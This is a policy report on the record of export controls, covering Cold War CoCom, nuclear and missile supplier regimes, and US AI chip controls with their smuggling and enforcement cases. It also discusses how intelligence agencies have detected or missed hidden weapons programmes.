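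The pattern across industries points the same way. Western controls were strictest on military technology, yet the Pentagon thought Soviet technology for tanks and artillery was about equal to the West's or slightly better. If the controls had been the main cause of the lag, the Soviet Union should have been furthest behind in weapons. (The controls may have contributed indirectly, since the armed forces took the best engineers and the first pick of scarce equipment, which left civilian industry with even less.)

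The Soviet Union saved design work by basing its main family of computers, called Ryad, on IBM's 360 and 370 machines. But a copied computer appears years after the original, when the original's maker is already working on something better. The National Academies panel thought that relying on outdated Western equipment might itself be widening the gap with the West.

The only large attempt to put a value on the controls was a 1985 study for the Defense Department. Military and technical experts reviewed about 2,000 applications to export goods directly to the Soviet bloc, most of which had been rejected, and picked out 79 that involved important technology. They estimated that receiving and using these items would have saved the Soviet Union $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year, and that NATO would have had to spend about as much to respond. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*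 questions these estimates because the study assumed that refusing a licence kept the goods from the Soviets, and that they could have made good use of them. Its panel asked for the supporting data but did not get it.

The panel accepted intelligence estimates that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology they bought illegally. It concluded that the controls raised the cost of Soviet efforts to acquire technology but "rarely" defeated them altogether. Nobody could tell the panel how much the controls had delayed any Soviet weapon.

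### The bill for exporters

American exporters complained that they were paying for controls their foreign competitors escaped. Consultants to the National Academies estimated that the controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985 and 188,000 jobs. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion of that, and lost sales to the Soviet bloc only $1.4 billion. The rest came from paperwork, refused licences, reduced research spending and lost profits at foreign subsidiaries. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the report and its authors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*.

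The $9.3 billion estimate mainly measures what it cost the United States to be stricter than its allies, not the cost of CoCom itself. The consultants compared the American system with one in which all CoCom members applied the same rules. The panel printed the estimate as a rough guide and did not base its recommendations on it.

Scientific instruments provide better evidence because the rules for them changed twice within a year. In April 1984 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for about half of the categories. By that autumn, exports were about 7 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been, after adjusting for exchange rates and foreign demand. The department brought back many of the controls at the end of the year, and by the following autumn exports were 12 per cent lower than expected. Customers could evidently buy elsewhere. The National Academies' *Finding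 Common Ground* (1991) traced American industry's complaints almost entirely to rules that the allies did not share.

### Nuclear suppliers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group often had to restrain sales to friendly countries, unlike CoCom, which was directed at a named enemy. India had made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. In 1978 they published guidelines that kept the trigger list's safeguards rule and included a call for special caution in selling plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. The guidelines are voluntary, and although members consult each other, each government decides on its own exports.

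The Nuclear Suppliers Group made whole plants much harder to buy. In 1978 France backed out of a deal to sell Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium. But Pakistan was already buying centrifuge parts in Europe, and the group's control list missed many of these because they had ordinary industrial uses. The members held no full meeting from 1978 until 1991, when inspectors in Iraq were uncovering a large weapons programme that had bought much of its equipment from Western companies. In 1992 they agreed on controls for about 65 dual-use items and decided to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards.

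The group has struggled to keep to that rule. In 2008 the United States persuaded it to exempt India, the country whose test had led to the group's creation. China, which joined in 2004, then supplied Pakistan with more reactors, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them. Nobody has produced a good estimate of how long the group's controls have delayed a bomb. They have presumably slowed would-be nuclear states and raised their expenses, but the home-built centrifuges that Kemp studied suggest that a competent government can avoid many of the controls.

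### Missiles

In April 1987 the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. Its main rule concerns rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all sales of these and never to sell factories for making them. They judge sales of a longer list of parts and materials case by case. The regime now has 35 members and, like the nuclear group, leaves each government to make its own decisions.

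The Missile Technology Control Regime's clearest success was against the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq in the 1980s. It was meant to carry about 500 kilograms some 1,000 kilometres. Argentina could not build it alone and relied on a network of European companies for engineers, guidance equipment and other technology. Once the companies' governments began to enforce the new rules, the project ran short of outside help. In June 1988 American customs agents also arrested a rocket engineer in California who was trying to send Egypt heat-resistant carbon material for missiles. Egypt withdrew in 1989. Argentina cancelled the missile in 1991 and joined the regime in 1993.

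Export controls were only one reason the project ended. Argentina was nearly bankrupt, and its new president, Carlos Menem, wanted good relations with Washington, which was pressing him to end it. The regime helped to stop a better missile, but Iraq also had a cheaper alternative that could hit cities more than 500 kilometres away. Its engineers extended the range of Soviet-made Scud missiles by enlarging the fuel tanks and fitting a lighter warhead, and Iraq fired these at Tehran in 1988 and at Israel in 1991.

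North Korea was a much harder case because it became a supplier. It got a few Scuds from Egypt around 1980, took them apart and learned to make its own. By 1988 Iran was firing North Korean copies at Iraqi cities. North Korea later sold a larger missile, the Nodong, to Pakistan and Iran, and both countries based missiles of their own on it. It never joined the regime and had little legitimate trade that other countries could threaten to cut off. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scuds to Yemen, but the United States let it continue because no law forbade the sale.

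India's space programme is one of the few cases where the delay caused by a refused technology transfer can be measured. In 1991 India agreed to buy Russian cryogenic engines, which burn very cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen, along with the technology to make them. Under American pressure, Russia decided in 1993 to supply only finished engines. India did not successfully fly its own cryogenic engine until January 2014. The refusal probably delayed India by many years, though some of that time might have passed anyway. It had little military value, because such fuel is hard to store and so poorly suited to missiles that must be ready for launch.

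### When denying equipment works

The success of export controls depends most on the number of suppliers. The National Academies panel thought the benefits of CoCom came mainly from controlling a narrow range of products, such as very fast computers, extremely precise test instruments and machines for making dense computer chips. Few companies made these, and one machine could make many other useful products. By contrast, the Pentagon thought trading companies might be shipping as many as 100 million ordinary chips to the Soviet bloc every year. The panel thought it impractical to control anything made and sold in such volume.

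Long lists of controlled goods use up inspectors' time. About 90 per cent of American licence applications were for exports to non-Communist countries, and roughly two-thirds were for goods that any CoCom member could have sent to China without asking the others. An American customs officer stationed abroad told a panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs".

Suppliers also have to agree on whom they are trying to stop. CoCom's members all saw the Soviet army as a threat, and they closed the committee in 1994, just over two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it, cannot veto each other's sales. Suppliers now disagree about which customers are dangerous, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's arguments over India and Pakistan showed.

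Even a united group of suppliers will fail if the buyer can make an adequate substitute. North Korea could copy the Scud because it was a simple rocket based on 1950s technology. The Soviet Union copied one of Intel's early microprocessors so closely that it kept most of the part number. But the Pentagon expected copying to become much harder as chips grew denser, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master the manufacturing process. The supply of advanced chips has also become unusually concentrated. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies.

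## Export controls on AI chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run large AI models, but it owns no chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one. China has companies working on each of these steps, but it would have to catch up on all of them to make the best chips at home.

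The United States doesn't own this supply chain and has no equivalent of CoCom. It relies partly on diplomatic pressure and partly on the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. That covers practically every advanced chip, so Nvidia needs the US government's permission to send one from Taiwan to Shanghai.

### How the rules work

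The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, decides whether a chip needs a licence mainly by its speed. Since October 2023 its main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800. Lower limits apply to chips with high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise wire many small ones together.

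Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China is in D:5, the group under an American arms embargo. A sale to a friendlier country may need no licence, unless BIS has put the buyer on its Entity List. BIS can also carry out end-use checks after a sale.

### Four years of changing rules

The first version of the rules, in October 2022, applied only to chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange without reducing the calculating speed and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. These sales stayed legal for a year. The analyst Gregory Allen told Congress in 2025 that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in that time exceeded $9 billion, though he had no separate figure for the two chips.

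BIS dropped the data-exchange test in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025. The Trump administration lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports. In December 2024, BIS had also added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more of the equipment China would need to make its own chips.

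The Biden administration's last attempt, the "diffusion" rule of January 2025, would have extended licensing to the whole world. Close allies could have bought chips freely, while most other countries would each have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years. Exporters and several allies strongly opposed the rule. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

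The US government also decided to allow sales of better chips to China. A rule that BIS published in the Federal Register in January 2026 set conditions for licensed sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount shipped to American customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers to stop banned organisations from using the chips remotely. The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, which the same administration had restricted nine months earlier, so the policy since 2022 is hard to describe as a steady tightening.

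### Renting instead of importing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS's old position that remote use was not an export also covered rented computing power. A laboratory in Beijing could train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not legally have installed at home.

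A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The limit covers data centres linked to work as one, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting a job between two connected buildings. An operator that takes on such customers later may also need a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

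Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. A Chinese company can therefore still rent a useful number of chips in one place without anyone needing a licence, but not enough to train a leading model quickly. It could also try to rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres.

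The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports, and that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

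The rule's main weakness is the word "knows", because a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customer, and smugglers have had several years' practice at making ownership hard to trace. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's demand for "robust due diligence" on ownership.

### How smugglers get chips into China

A smuggler starts with a harmless-looking buyer outside China. The buyer may be a shell company that buys small lots from resellers, or a real cloud business that buys in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, keeps some of the chips and sends the rest to China. In one federal case the buyer was a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which prosecutors said had never dealt in property.

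The buyer then gives the seller a false statement about who will use the chips and where. The goods go to a transit country, often Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, where brokers repack them and change the paperwork. Chinese sellers have told reporters of shipments labelled as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In a Texas case, workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

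Once the chips are in China, sellers can advertise them openly because selling them there is legal. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips in a partial search of three Chinese online marketplaces. The profits are large; one broker reportedly sold servers worth about $50 million for $103 million.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had limited resources to stop chip smuggling. Its 2025 budget was $191 million, and it had roughly 600 staff to cover every controlled product and country. For several years it had only one officer stationed in Southeast Asia to check shipments. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million on three reported deals, while BIS spent roughly $55 million a year on enforcement. For 2026, the White House asked Congress to give the bureau $313 million.

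### How many chips got through

CNAS (2023) predicted that smugglers could get thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year if they tried. Its 2025 paper gave a much higher estimate for 2024, about 140,000 chips, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It measures chips in H100-equivalents, so that a faster chip counts for more. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch also reports that Aqib Zakaria, of the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 over the same period, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

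Epoch combined two estimates of how many AI chips were diverted to China. For the first, its researchers added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted this total down for false or exaggerated claims and up for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell, and got about 700,000.

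The two methods gave similar answers, which is encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of data and each method has a very wide range. The first method depends mainly on the share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch assumed about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected as often as those crimes. The upper end of the range could easily be wrong, but the lower end seems fairly solid because it is close to what reporters and prosecutors have already alleged.

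The prosecutions provide firmer figures for individual schemes, though most of these are still allegations. In the largest case, brought in 2026, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and most of the servers the front company ordered for the defendants were diverted there. In the Texas case, Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty. Prosecutors valued the chips that the scheme had exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

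### What smuggling adds to China's stock

Epoch's figures are enough to work out how much difference the smuggled chips make. The alleged diversions of 300,000 H100-equivalents equal about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself. That legal and domestic stock was therefore about 1.2 million (300,000 ÷ 0.25). Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents increases it by 55 per cent, to 1.86 million. The result changes a good deal across Epoch's range:

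| H100-equivalents smuggled by end of 2025 | Increase in China's stock | Smuggled share of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 24% | 19% |
| 660,000 (central) | 55% | 35% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 133% | 57% |

Epoch estimates that 660,000 is roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, about as much as the American company xAI had. That implies a world total of about 22 million, of which China had 8 or 9 per cent, including the smuggled chips. This share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, so it understates the computing power those companies could use.

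Licensed sales could matter more than smuggling. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the January 2026 limit on these sales at about 900,000 H200-equivalents. On Epoch's measure, that is more than the central estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. But Beijing's treatment of the H20 suggests that it won't necessarily let Chinese companies buy all that the limit allows.

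### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres, has become the main test of whether BIS can enforce these rules. By the official account, BIS began investigating it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

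Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to a letter from senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some or all of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but the gap doesn't prove this, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

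BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the check. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. BIS did not find that they had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

No charges in the case were public as of 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. On 8 December the Justice Department linked Megaspeed to a multibillion-dollar scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips, according to Farrell (2026), *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*. No court has yet tested the allegation, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

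Officials and lawmakers disagree about why the listing took so long. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents in August 2025, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had permitted Nvidia to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case "strictly by the book". *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some officials still thought the contact could taint the investigation, and that the Justice Department later asked BIS to pause its work.

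The people involved describe this differently. A Commerce official said Kessler had not explicitly authorised the contact beforehand. Teter told two House committees that he had wanted to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information. He said he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, State and Defense had urged Commerce for months to blacklist the company (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to answer senators' questions on 17 December.

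None of this shows that Nvidia's email changed the outcome. The Justice Department often takes over an investigation when it becomes criminal, and prosecutors may ask another agency to wait to avoid alerting a suspect. But BIS agents had already alerted Megaspeed by visiting its offices and questioning its chief executive. A listing in the summer of 2025 would have stopped other American suppliers from selling to it, with little obvious harm to the criminal case.

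The dispute also seems to have affected who makes the rules. When BIS issued its remote-access rule on 16 November, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS (2026)). The Commerce Department has the awkward job of both promoting American exports and restricting some of them.

### Did the controls buy time?

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that if the United States allowed no chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power that year as China. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a less powerful version of one of Nvidia's newer chips, the ratio would fall below four. The first figure is an upper limit because it assumes perfect controls, and real controls have been far from perfect. Still, the difference between the two figures shows how much the American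 lead in computing power depends on what the United States sells to China.

Chinese companies have not been able to replace those chips themselves. Kessler told Congress in 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The Effective Altruism Forum post cites estimates for 2026 that average the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. CNAS found in 2025 that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

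The controls have affected AI models much less than chips. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, although China has less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Chinese laboratories have used their chips efficiently, learned from published research and copied some abilities by distillation. They also had H800s bought legally and chips rented abroad. But benchmark scores don't measure how many people a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, and a shortage of chips probably limits these more than it limits the scores.

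Critics argue that the controls gave China's chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Chinese AI companies used to prefer Nvidia's chips and better software, so Huawei had trouble selling them an alternative. Once the controls made Nvidia an unreliable supplier, buying Chinese chips became a sensible precaution. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025, saying that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50. He has since said that China is "right behind us". Nvidia loses money from the controls, so he has a reason to say this, but his account of the incentives is plausible.

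The controls may not have caused China's push for independence in chipmaking. Beijing set up a large state fund for the industry in 2014 and made it a national priority the next year, well before the United States imposed the controls in 2022. When the United States allowed Nvidia's H20 chip back on sale in 2025, the Chinese government discouraged its own companies from buying it, which suggests that lack of access was not its only reason for wanting domestic chips. The controls probably increased China's spending and urgency, but China would eventually have tried to replace Nvidia's chips even with free access to them.

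Both sides could be right, because the controls can reduce China's supply of chips now and increase it later. The choice depends on how much the next few years matter. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2030 should favor the controls even if they lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035, while someone who expects slower progress has more reason to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. Selling H200s while restricting better chips is a compromise, but it gives up much of the present advantage and is unlikely to persuade Beijing to stop investing in its own chip industry.

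Controls on chipmaking equipment look stronger than controls on the chips themselves. A smuggler can hide a few hundred chips in a shipment of toys, but an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from selling one to China since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for producing working chips. If they are right, China will have gone about 11 years without the machines, though developing its own would have taken many of those years even without the controls.

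## Finding hidden weapons programmes

Refusing export licences, imposing sanctions and sabotaging a weapons programme all depend on someone suspecting the programme in time. Governments rarely admit that they want a forbidden weapon. Intelligence services hardly ever see a whole programme, so they have to interpret fragments, such as a new fence in the desert or an odd order for steel.

### Where the clues come from

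Satellite photographs are good for finding large things outdoors. A reactor needs cooling, and infrared sensors can pick up its heat. But a camera can't show what people are doing under a roof, and a centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary-looking building. The target may also know when the satellite will pass over.

Intercepted messages can reveal who is directing and funding a programme, but agencies first need to know whose messages to collect, and careful officials use couriers or strong encryption. Purchases can expose a programme years before it produces anything, though analysts may miss parts that a country makes itself or that have an innocent use. Alexander Bollfrass, who spent several years comparing Cold War estimates in government archives, reports on the political science site Good Authority that analysts usually did worse on programmes that imported a lot. He had expected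 imports to make a programme easier to follow.

Air and soil samples provide physical evidence. Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel releases krypton-85, a gas that can drift a long way. Inspectors can also wipe a cloth over a wall and find uranium particles too small to see, and the mix of isotopes shows how enriched the uranium is. Centrifuges leak very little, though, so inspectors usually have to get inside the building.

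Someone who has worked in a programme can explain its purpose, which a photograph cannot show. But defectors may invent stories to get money, asylum or a war. Inspectors can check these stories if the host government lets them, but it can also deceive them. In the early 1980s Argentina was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant, and an American embassy official asked to visit after satellites photographed the site. The Argentines staged a tour in which "everything was camouflaged", according to a former official quoted in Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*.

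The last stage, turning nuclear material into a weapon, is especially hard to spot. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) points out that this work can take place in small laboratories, which is why agencies mostly watch for the production of plutonium and enriched uranium.

### Programmes that analysts missed

Groves thought the Soviet Union would take 20 years to get the bomb, and Truman thought it would never match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Intelligence analysts came closer, but from July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, according to a history published by the CIA.

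On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Six days later the CIA's director told Truman about "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, in a report that the National Security Archive has published. The news evidently didn't reach everyone. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes a CIA paper that still gave mid-1953 as the likely date for a Soviet bomb three days before Truman announced the test. Air sampling had worked, but because it could detect only an explosion, it gave no warning before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

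Very tight Soviet security partly explains the mistake. Burr adds that the analysts gave little weight to reports about the production of calcium, which the Soviets used to make uranium metal. According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton blames poor organisation. Groves had run the wartime search for a German bomb, but nobody had the same control over the effort against the Soviet Union.

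Iraq hid its programme while inspectors were regularly visiting the country. It belonged to the NPT, and the IAEA checked the fuel it had declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi engineers were enriching uranium with calutrons, electromagnetic machines used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. Western analysts were looking for centrifuges and hardly considered calutrons, which the United States had abandoned as wasteful.

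When the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than 20. After the war, a defector told the Americans about the calutrons. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks carrying the calutrons away. The IAEA's members responded by drawing up the additional protocol. Allison and Herzog argue that detection usually improves this way, in jumps after a crisis.

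India's nuclear tests of May 1998 surprised Washington, even though the location of the test site was well known. Satellites had photographed preparations there in 1995, and the American ambassador showed Indian officials a picture while urging them to stop. They stopped, but they also learned what the satellites could detect. In 1998 the engineers worked mostly at night, returned vehicles to their usual places by morning and covered the cables with sand. The governing party had promised nuclear weapons in its election manifesto, but David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who investigated for the CIA, concluded that analysts had expected Indian politicians to think like American ones. The New York Sun's *In Search of Real Time Answers* contrasts the surprise with China's first test in 1964, which American intelligence had anticipated.

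Western intelligence agencies' largest miss was probably the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug and vaccine institutes that worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said that it employed more than 30,000 people. Western governments suspected that the Soviets were cheating, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. But Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Satellites were little help, because a factory growing germs for vaccines looks much like one growing them for weapons.

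In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described what the network did. The programme had been running for about 15 years, and he was the first witness who could explain it to the West. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account.

### The false alarm over Iraq

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed view of the American intelligence agencies, judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The nuclear judgment relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but the Energy Department's specialists, who knew more about centrifuges, correctly thought the tubes suited artillery rockets better.

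Claims about mobile germ factories came mostly from an Iraqi exile code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence was questioning. He later admitted making them up. Documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 they reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded that month anyway, and their search teams found no stockpiles.

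Lord Butler's inquiry into British intelligence on Iraq's weapons reported in July 2004. It found no deliberate distortion by the analysts, but some of MI6's main sources had been unreliable, and the government's published dossier had left out warnings about how thin the evidence was. Butler also thought that the analysts had overreacted to missing so much before 1991 and were inclined to assume the worst.

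The American commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Analysts had assumed that Saddam Hussein still had them and took the lack of evidence as a sign that he had hidden them well. The commission found no case of political pressure changing a judgment, though it conceded that the atmosphere had not encouraged doubt. It had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence, so it could say little about the government's part in the mistake.

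### How Iran's plants came to light

Detection worked better in Iran. In August 2002 an exile group publicly identified a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which American agencies had probably been watching already. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and found a pilot centrifuge plant and a much larger one under construction. Iran delayed their access to Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, for months and renovated the building, but their swabs still picked up enriched uranium. The samples proved that Iran's account was incomplete, but they didn't show that Iran had made bomb material, because much of the uranium had arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan.

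Western agencies then found another enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, apparently after learning that the plant had been discovered. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the discovery a few days later. The plant had not started operating, so the warning came about as early as a government can expect.

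Iran's intentions were harder to judge. In 2005 American intelligence agencies described Iran as determined to build a bomb, but in 2007 they concluded that it had halted its weapons design work in 2003. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008) notes that the judgment of Iran's capability had barely changed. The two assessments differed mainly on what Iran wanted.

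Even when good intelligence reveals a weapons programme, governments still have the harder job of stopping it. According to an article in the CIA's journal, policymakers decided, "rightly or wrongly", that they had no strong means of blocking the programmes of North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan once these were well under way. Pressure on Israel's French and Norwegian suppliers might have stopped its programme at the start, but other governments were slow to understand the programme. West German intelligence was still looking for proof of an Israeli weapon in 1985, when newspapers were already reporting one, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*.

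### How often American estimates were right

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount made the best-known attempt to measure how accurately American intelligence has judged nuclear weapons programmes. An early version of their study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They compared what American intelligence believed about each programme with what later came to light, and classed the estimates as too high, too low or correct. Overestimates were by far the most common. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that by 2010 Montgomery counted nine of the 16 as overestimates, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

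They also tested four kinds of explanation: policy, culture, organisations and institutions. All played a part, but policy mattered most, because analysts tended to reach conclusions that suited what their government was already doing. Montgomery gave the example of North Korea, where American warnings about a secret uranium programme grew stronger in 2002 as the Bush administration was taking a harder line. He doubted the claim. But in November 2010, months after he made this argument, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. The warnings may still have exaggerated what existed in 2002, but the example now supports his case much less well.

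Other researchers have reached nearly opposite conclusions. Bollfrass found that British and American estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments of foreign nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Close to 80 per cent of those he could test were right. Most of the errors came in the late 1950s, and he thinks the analysts improved by learning from them.

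Some of this disagreement probably comes from what each researcher counted. Montgomery and Mount looked only at states suspected of trying to build a bomb. An agency that correctly reported every year that Canada was not building one would get no credit in their study, though it would in a count of individual estimates. Analysts can also make both errors about the same country. In October 1964 American analysts thought that India could have about a dozen bombs by 1970, which was roughly 20 years too early. Yet they gave no warning before India tested a nuclear device in May 1974.

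Bollfrass studied estimates of India and Argentina and found that American, British and West German analysts usually described a country's existing equipment accurately. They had much more trouble judging what its leaders intended, and collecting more information about intentions did not reliably help.

### Why the errors persist

Much nuclear and biological work is dual-use, so the leaders' intentions are often the main difference between a legal programme and an illegal one. Sometimes spies can't discover whether leaders intend to build a weapon because the leaders haven't decided, as was the case in India for years.

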